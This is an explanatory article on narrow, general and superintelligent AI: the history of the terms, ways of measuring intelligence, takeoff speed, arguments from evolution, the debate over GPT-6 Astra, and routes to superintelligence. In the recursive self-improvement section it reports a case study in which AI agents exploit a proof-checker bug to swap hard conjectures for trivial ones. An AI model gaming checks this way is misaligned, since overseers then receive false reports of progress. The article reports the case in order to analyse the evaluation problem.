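# From Narrow to General to Superintelligent AI, and the Arguments from Darwinian Evolution

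## What are narrow, general and superintelligent AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Forecasts commonly divide its development into three stages. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI, or narrow AI) performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters who expect AI to pass through all three stages often appeal to biological evolution. It is the only process that has already produced a general intelligence, so its history might provide evidence about whether and how quickly AI will reach the later stages.

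AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, is a standard example of narrow AI. It played the board game better than any human and could do nothing else. People dispute every real candidate for AGI, so an imagined example is safer. Such a system could work as a remote employee, keeping a firm's accounts one month, answering customers' complaints the next and planning an office move after that, each about as well as an ordinary person with the same instructions. An ASI could find a treatment within a year for a disease that would occupy a whole research field for a decade, and it would be just as far ahead of people in law, engineering and diplomacy.

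Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are hard to classify as narrow, general or superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### Where the words come from

Superintelligence was the first of the three stages to be named. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence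 explosion". The paper introduced new terms for an older idea, although History of Information credits it with originating the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates Good's first description of the explosion to 1959 and records Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Fifteen years after Good's paper, the philosopher John Searle introduced two terms that people have confused with the stages ever since. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has one. Neither term refers to the breadth of a system's abilities. Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such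 as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was narrow by any standard, but anyone who held that it understood the stories was making a strong-AI claim.

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the language. If Searle is right, a machine could equal people at every task without being strong AI in his sense. A forecast that "strong AI" will arrive by a certain year is therefore ambiguous unless its author says whether the term means human-level performance or actual understanding.

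The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace people in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious, which distinguishes his term from Searle's "strong AI". His definition has no upper limit, so it also covers superintelligence. Gubrud expected real systems to develop through unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence.

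Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and the current usage comes from a later, independent proposal. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI provisionally called "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates it to 2007. The word "general" alludes to the *g* factor, psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a history of the research field, also traces the concept to the *g* factor. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an overstatement,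 because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

The bottom stage, narrow AI, needed a name only once there was something to contrast it with. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper critical of the three-stage scheme, follows a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in defining narrow AI as AI that performs a specific useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so at human level or better. Such systems can be extremely capable. It is less clear who coined the phrase. IBM attributes it to Goertzel, but Goertzel says Kurzweil was already contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI" when the editors were looking for a title. Goertzel disliked that pairing because Searle had already claimed the term "strong AI", and he rejected "weak AI" too because a chess computer such as Deep Blue is not weak.

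The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" in the title of a 1998 essay, where he defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term to a wide readership. In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published two long essays on his site Wait But Why that drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil and presented ANI, AGI and ASI as successive "calibers" of AI. The essays popularised this sequence. They also gave "weak AI" and "strong AI" as other names for the first two calibers, which spread Searle's terms to a large audience with a meaning he had not given them.

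The sequence from narrow to general to superintelligent AI combines ideas from writers who were addressing different subjects. Good wrote about machines that design machines, Gubrud about military stability and Goertzel about a research programme, and none of them measured the distance from one stage to the next.

### How far apart the stages are

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks already, because its weakest abilities will be the last to reach the median. The threshold depends on the comparison group. Genewein and colleagues equate theirs with the "Competent" level in an earlier DeepMind scheme by Meredith Morris and colleagues, but that scheme's threshold is the median among *skilled* adults. A framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and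 others uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides intelligence into ten domains. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent on that framework, according to Fortune (2026).

In the DeepMind paper, the benchmark for ASI is an organisation rather than an individual. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 10,000, the smallest that fits the description, that means doing 100,000 years of expert work within one year. Part of this is headcount, since the paper's definition allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

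They give the imagined experts only the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, which would make a definition relative to human performance a moving target. Without a fixed date, the experts could, in the extreme case, win any contest by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. The authors also consider a higher bar, on which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it would make practically no difference to its performance. They decline to adopt it, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct an ASI towards results that people find worthwhile.

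Behind these verbal definitions stands a mathematical one that Genewein and colleagues use as a guide without computing it, the Legg–Hutter score. In symbols it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the system under test, the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate, V(π, μ) is the reward that the system can expect to earn on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of description, so simple tasks count for most. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly. On this measure intelligence is a continuum from the simplest programs up to AIXI, and "AGI" and "ASI" are two regions on it with no natural boundary between them. Whether one number can rank real systems is a matter of dispute.

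Whether a machine counts as superintelligent can depend on the definition. One example is a machine that does every cognitive job as well as a competent specialist in that job, and no better. It diagnoses like a practising physician, drafts contracts like a practising lawyer and writes software like a professional programmer. Gubrud would call it an AGI. It probably also qualifies as ASI under Urban's definition, which begins with a computer just a little smarter than a human across the board, because no human is a specialist in everything. It fails Good's test because the best people in each field still beat it. Genewein and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case and place it between their two stages, as arguably a form of superintelligence but well short of the one they define.

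We can't say how long it will take to get from AGI to ASI until both terms are defined. If AGI means matching the median human and ASI means the lowest level Urban counts as superintelligence, a single improved version of the same model might be enough. If we keep that definition of AGI but use DeepMind's definition of ASI, the machine has to go from the ability of one ordinary person to more than that of an entire research field. Two forecasters who agree on every future event could therefore give answers decades apart because they define the terms differently.

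### What takeoff means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it, whatever the speed or cause. "Intelligence explosion" is more specific about both. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

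Writers define slow and fast takeoff differently. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, every one-year doubling would pass the test automatically, as the last year of a four-year window.

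Even this "slow" takeoff would be quick. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times what the world economy has ever sustained. If growth rose to 20 per cent, stayed there for four years and only then reached 100 per cent, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, although it would probably be moderate on Bostrom's timescales. If growth jumped straight from 4 per cent to 100 per cent, Christiano would call it fast. Anyone can apply this test afterwards, but it measures economic output rather than machine capability, so a laboratory could have a superintelligence for some time before growth rose.

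Whether takeoff is continuous or discontinuous is a separate question from how fast it is. A continuous takeoff follows from earlier trends, however fast those trends are, while a discontinuous one breaks sharply from them. If the abilities of AI systems had been doubling every few months and kept doubling at that rate past the human level, the takeoff would be very fast but still continuous, and observers could have predicted it by extrapolating the trend. Much of the argument from evolution concerns continuity, because it depends on whether human intelligence developed gradually from ape intelligence or broke sharply from it.

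### Natural selection, and five uses of it

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants that leave more copies than their rivals. It requires organisms that differ, offspring that inherit some of the differences, and differences that affect how many offspring survive to breed. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or variant in its environment. Actual success also depends on chance, since lightning can kill the fittest animal in a herd. Fitness varies with the environment. Thick fur, for example, raises it in the Arctic and lowers it in the tropics. Small advantages add up over generations. In a simple model without sex or chance, a variant that starts in one organism in a thousand and leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its rivals makes up half the population after about 700 generations. The process follows no plan, and selection does not favour a trait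 for benefits that would come only in the distant future. Greater intelligence therefore spreads only where it produces more surviving offspring than other uses of the energy and time that a larger brain takes.

Writers on AI use evolution in five ways. Some take it as proof that intelligence can be produced, since an unguided process produced ours and engineers can plan. Others estimate the effort of building AGI from the total computation that ancestral nervous systems performed. Some argue that AI might pull far ahead of humans in a short time, as humans did with the other apes. Others see an accelerating trend, in which the great steps from the first cells to industrial society come at shrinking intervals and superintelligence is the next step due. Finally, some argue that natural selection acts on AI systems themselves, because people copy, alter and discard those systems, and the variants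 that spread may be the more capable ones.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) is an early example that combines several of these uses. It observes that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one at the level of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Newton's equal could design its own successor and set off an "explosive" development in science. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but acknowledged that he might be wrong. The missed date is stronger evidence against his cost estimate than against the structure of his argument. That structure assumes that the time evolution spent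 on a stage measures how hard the stage is for engineers, and that a lizard, a baby and Newton differ in their amount of a single quantity.

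## Do the three stages lie on a single scale?

Putting narrow, general and superintelligent AI in a sequence suggests that each stage has more of some quantity than the one before. Good assumed this when he ranked a lizard, a baby and Newton, and so does anyone who calls a system "halfway to AGI". Without such a quantity, a forecaster can describe the three stages but can't say how far apart they are or how fast AI is moving from one to the next.

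The best-known attempt to define the quantity is the Legg–Hutter score, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase precisely. An environment is any task that a computer could simulate, from tic-tac-toe to an office job. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Its score is its success summed over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

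There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. An environment whose shortest description takes 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 30. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward the same preference. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

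The measure ranks very different systems on one scale without using people as the standard. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess and badly at everything else, and the measure gives chess very little weight because chess is complex. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that records what followed each of its actions, usually repeats whatever worked best and occasionally tries something at random. A learner with a longer memory ranks higher, and one that also plans ahead higher still. AIXI ranks highest because it always takes the action with the best expected result. Narrow AI therefore ranks low because it is narrow, even if it does its one job very well.

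The measure is less useful for locating "human level". Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

Nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program that describes each environment. Finding it would mean checking what every shorter program produces, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) offer a practical estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but it can sample only a few of the infinitely many environments.

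The choice of weights is a deeper problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so a task as complex as diagnosing a patient would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

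Program length also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a suitably chosen language can bring any computable strategy, even doing nothing, as close as one likes to the highest available score. In such a language, a very short program describes a world that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that strategy, and this world dominates the sum. A similar choice of language puts AIXI near the bottom of the scale.

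Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines. They may be right, but someone still has to decide which languages are acceptable, and that decision affects the ranking.

### The ladder and the monkey

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the single scale in a 2017 essay. He compares it to the pre-Darwinian ladder of being, which ranked every animal below humans. Evolution branches, and every living species has some three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly argues that intelligence also can't be placed on one ladder, because it consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand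 acorns, which no human could do, but it is not very intelligent in other ways. He doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence.

Equally evolved species can still be ranked on a single trait, as cats and blue whales can by weight, so the branching of evolution doesn't settle the question. Kelly's animals could also be ranked by number of neurons, though it is disputable whether that number tracks ability. His case depends on the squirrel example, and so on whether mental abilities vary independently. In people they mostly don't. People who score well on verbal tests also tend to score well on spatial and numerical ones, and the *g* factor measures that tendency. But humans all have the same kind of brain, so the pattern may not hold for other animals or for machines. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could earn a respectable IQ score using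 algorithms written for IQ questions and be almost useless at anything else.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) challenges the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Enthusiasts made this claim about Deep Blue, about IBM's question-answering system Watson and about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

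Mitchell's objection applies even if Kelly is wrong and intelligence can be measured by one number, because a method that has raised the number so far may not keep raising it. Height is a single scale, and the monkey does gain height by climbing, but it can't climb past the top of the tree.

Her examples have turned out differently. Success at one task is evidence of progress towards generality when the method behind it carries over to other tasks. Deep Blue's chess search did not grow into a general system, but GPT-3's successors now write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and operate office programs, and their training still starts from the same basic method of predicting text.

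### Being better at almost everything

A small example shows why a single ranking is hard to defend and how much we can still conclude without one. Suppose three systems take four tests, each marked out of 100.

| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 60 | 97 |
| Writing software | 90 | 60 | 93 |
| Recalling last month's instructions | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Finding the way round an unfamiliar building | 35 | 55 | 60 |

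If all four tests count equally, A averages 65 and B averages 60, so A seems more intelligent. But if theorems and software count for 10 per cent each, and memory and navigation for 40 per cent each, A drops to 48.5 while B stays at 60. We can't tell from the scores which set of weights to use. A software company would choose the first set, and a courier firm would choose something closer to the second.

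System C beats both of the others on every test, so it ranks first however the tests are weighted. This is the natural reply to Kelly. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as superiority across virtually all tasks, which an examiner can check task by task without combining the scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that if AGI means expert-level performance on every task, the term remains coherent even when a system's abilities are very uneven.

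The reply works, but it gives a forecaster less information than a scale would. It doesn't rank A against B. It shows that C is ahead but not by how much, so it can't support a claim that C is twice as intelligent or that intelligence is doubling every year. The word "virtually" also allows exceptions, and deciding which exceptions are acceptable still means choosing weights.

Kelly also doubts that anything like C can be built to surpass people. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That is true when resources are fixed, but with more computing power or better algorithms, a system can improve at everything at once, just as a new laptop can be both lighter and faster than an old one. A superintelligence also only has to surpass people, so it could still lose at chess to a dedicated chess program. Kelly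 grants that machines as a class physically outdo any individual person, although no single machine does. Since DeepMind's definition lets a single ASI consist of many instances, a well-organised collection of specialists might qualify.

### Levels and domains

Researchers have also proposed finer schemes than the three stages. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how many tasks it covers. Of its five performance levels, "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, "Competent" means reaching the median of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means outperforming everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In 2023, *Levels of AGI* classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as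 general but only Emerging. AlphaFold therefore ranks higher on performance and ChatGPT on generality, so neither is simply further along than the other.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI systems, reports that Morris and colleagues drew on nine earlier accounts of AGI, including Searle's and Gubrud's. They judge a system by what it can do rather than how it works, so they require neither consciousness nor a body. They also include learning new skills among an AGI's abilities. A system can qualify without being in use, because legal or safety concerns might keep a capable one off the market.

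The ten-domain framework by Hendrycks, Bengio and others does produce a single score, with each domain counting for a tenth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. They describe the profile as uneven, with high marks for reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and low marks for speed and for storing long-term memories. The total does not show this unevenness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90 per cent, even though it could not remember the next day what a colleague had told it.

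The same authors class ChatGPT as narrow AI, as they say most experts still do. But they define narrow AI as a system that performs a single function, and ChatGPT can both draft contracts and correct software. It also doesn't meet their definition of AGI, which requires the ability to do almost any intellectual task that a human can, so it has no obvious place among the three stages.

Such uneven abilities are usually called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Even on a single question, a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a wrong one stated confidently.

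AI systems tend to be uneven in similar ways, however. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a range of systems. Factual memory, language and social understanding are among the strongest. Planning is among the weakest, as is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The systems' profiles have much the same shape and differ mainly in overall level. A single number might therefore rank these systems fairly well, at least while developers keep building them in similar ways. It would be less useful for comparing them with people, who grasp object permanence before they can talk.

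### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

A public dispute over where current systems belong began in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people would probably look back on "about this time" as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

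Some of Astra's results are far beyond what an ordinary person could achieve. OpenAI reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also says that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. Astra's results on more routine work are weaker. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step work. Both scores leave plenty of room for improvement, though they don't show how an office worker would have done.

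Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out both the rules and the goal, and human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

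The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models. There is a good case for using the adapted harness to compare Astra with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapted harness, Astra took fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still denies that mastering the test proves AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of life.

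The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had not said what he meant by AGI. He also argued that Astra falls short of the usual definitions and that good benchmark results don't show general ability, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had earlier drawn up with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026).

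OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this standard. It also published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Other researchers think AI has already crossed the threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. In their view, people resist this conclusion because they make unfair comparisons and judge machines by how human they seem.

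Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, notes that researchers disagree about whether the term "AGI" is coherent. Several definitions are clear enough, but they give different answers for Astra. It plausibly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is DeepMind's standard, though a handful of difficult tests can't establish that. It hasn't been shown to meet OpenAI's standard, and it is a long way from meeting Marcus and Brundage's. People who accept all of Astra's scores can therefore still disagree about whether it is an AGI. A more useful question is whether it can finish long jobs without supervision and remember what it learned from them.

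### Superhuman before it is general

System A in the table shows why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Suppose the median person scores 60 on each of the four tests, and an AGI must score at least 60 on all of them. A is already far ahead of people at theorems and software, but it becomes an AGI only when its memory and navigation scores reach 60. By then its other scores will probably be even higher. A system could match people without surpassing them only if all its abilities reached the human level at about the same time. Astra has developed unevenly, as they expect, with near-perfect mathematics and patchy office work.

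Few people could match even a system that performed exactly at the human median on every task. If twenty abilities were independent, only about one person in a million would reach the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but most people are still below average at something.

By the time AI's weakest abilities reach the human level, it will therefore already have much of what defines superintelligence. How soon the rest follows depends on why those abilities were weak. If developers had neglected them, the remaining gap could close quickly. If they depend on something that current methods can't supply, as Mitchell suspects of common sense, AI could stay far above people at some tasks and below them at others for a long time. Mathematics and programming are among AI's strongest abilities, and AI research relies heavily on both, so AI could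 speed up its own development well before anyone agrees that it is general.

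## By what routes could AI move from one stage to the next?

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody knew how to build a general AI, and he compared several possible methods. One was evolutionary search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Another was brain emulation, scanning a brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, then simulating them on a computer. He also discussed designing a machine that learns, which Turing had proposed in 1950. Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind.

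Learning machines have advanced much further than evolved programs or emulated brains. To make a large language model, developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, they adjust those numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next in a vast collection of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The finished model can reason at length before answering, look things up and run other software.

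Turing's comparison with a child only partly fits this method. The network does start almost blank and gets its abilities from training, but developers normally freeze its numbers before they release it, so it doesn't keep learning as a child does. Genewein and colleagues see a fairly broad consensus that the present method won't reach AGI without additions. Researchers are working on much longer memory, learning that continues after release, and reliable decisions in interactive settings.

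A theoretical argument suggests the method could go a long way. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, combines a predictor that considers every computable explanation of its observations with a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining builds a limited version of the predictor, and that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning might supply the planner. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. At best, it means there is no known theoretical barrier below superintelligence, and systems built with an affordable amount of computing might still fall far short of it.

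Evolutionary search from scratch has fallen behind other routes, partly because of the computation it would need, but some systems still use evolutionary search as a component. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model, instead of random mutation, to propose changes to a program, then tests the results and keeps the best. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices. Another proposed route is to emulate a human brain, which nobody has done.

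### Four pathways beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up, new paradigms, collectives of many AIs, and recursive self-improvement. AI could advance along all of them at once. They also list seven possible frictions, each with factors that might counteract it, and leave open how strong each friction will be.

Scaling means training and running larger models with more data and computing power. It is the only pathway with enough history to fit a forecast to. The usual measure of its pace is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and three trends contribute to it. Better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect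 as tripling the hardware. Multiplied together, they give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there would be room for more instances than there are people.

Growth in investment is the factor least likely to last. If annual spending of $100 billion grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would exceed $900 trillion, several times the world's annual output. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed computing job about fourfold a year, on the authors' conservative estimate. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if the most capable models stopped improving, tasks that only the richest laboratories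 can now afford would become cheap.

More effective compute doesn't necessarily bring a proportional gain in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, then increasing compute tenfold each year adds one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

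Two of their frictions bear mainly on scaling. One is the "data wall", where models are growing faster than the supply of new human text, and developers may run out of good text later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to make it worse, but a model can search for better answers than it would give at first and learn from those. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, with no human games to copy. Go has clear rules and an undisputed winner, so the approach should carry over more easily to mathematics and programming than to diplomacy. The other friction is the demand for money, energy and chips. Moving data between thousands of chips can also take longer than the calculations, so a data centre with twice the chips may do less than twice the work.

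New paradigms are harder to forecast, because anyone who could describe the next breakthrough in detail would already have worked out most of it. Candidates include hardware modelled on neurons and systems that use reinforcement learning from the start. This pathway matters most if pretrained neural networks prove insufficient, which is another of the listed frictions. Some of these networks' faults, such as stating falsehoods confidently, have lessened with each generation, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

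A related friction, hypothesized by Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, is the "abstraction barrier". Language models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and Lerchner doubts that computation alone can produce fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This can't be tested, because that much pre-Newtonian text doesn't exist. AI systems have recently produced new mathematics, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but solving problems that people have already posed is a weak test of whether a system can form its own concepts. If the barrier is real, AI would have to develop new concepts by observing and testing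 the physical world, and could improve no faster than its experiments allowed.

A collective of AGIs might become superintelligent even if no single member did. Large companies already do things that no employee could do alone, and AGIs would have advantages over human employees. A firm could create thousands more of them within hours, and they could share what they learned directly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker at once, so the firm would need fewer layers of management. But groups outperform individuals partly because their members differ, and copies of one model have the same blind spots. Researchers do not yet know how much a collective gains from size.

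Recursive self-improvement can work through code, data or cooperation. AI can write better algorithms and design better chips, which Genewein and colleagues compare to genetic evolution. It can also produce proofs, tools and training examples that later systems use, as in cultural evolution. A group of AIs can divide up its work and use the time saved to expand and specialise further. In humans, genetic change was slow and most recent advances came from culture. AI developers can rewrite a system's design directly, so the counterpart of genetic change could play a much larger part in AI's progress.

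This loop requires a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, but people may be unable to judge the answers quickly enough once systems surpass human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. In a case study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A similar bug in an automated research programme could produce reports of rapid progress when there was none.

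Two frictions remain. Research may get harder as a field matures, which is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's critique below, and people may slow AI down deliberately. Accidents, job losses or public anger could lead governments to cap its development, although competition between companies and countries discourages them from doing so. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

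### When does self-improvement accelerate?

Suppose A measures how good AI algorithms are. Better algorithms make more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of this feedback by an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that follows from a 1 per cent rise in A when the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay the same. If ε is constant,

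rate of improvement = c · A^ε,

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(ε − 1). When ε is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress slows in percentage terms. When ε is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential. When ε is greater than 1, growth speeds itself up. If it stays at such a value, the growth is hyperbolic, meaning that A would reach infinity at a definite date.

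Each time A doubles, the next doubling time is multiplied by 2^(1 − ε). With an elasticity ε of about 1.32, each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, and with an elasticity of about 0.74 it takes 120 per cent as long. The total times below assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doublings | Multiple of the starting level | Each takes 80% as long | Each takes 12 months | Each takes 120% as long |
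|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 32 | 40 months | 60 months | 89 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 54 months | 120 months | 312 months |
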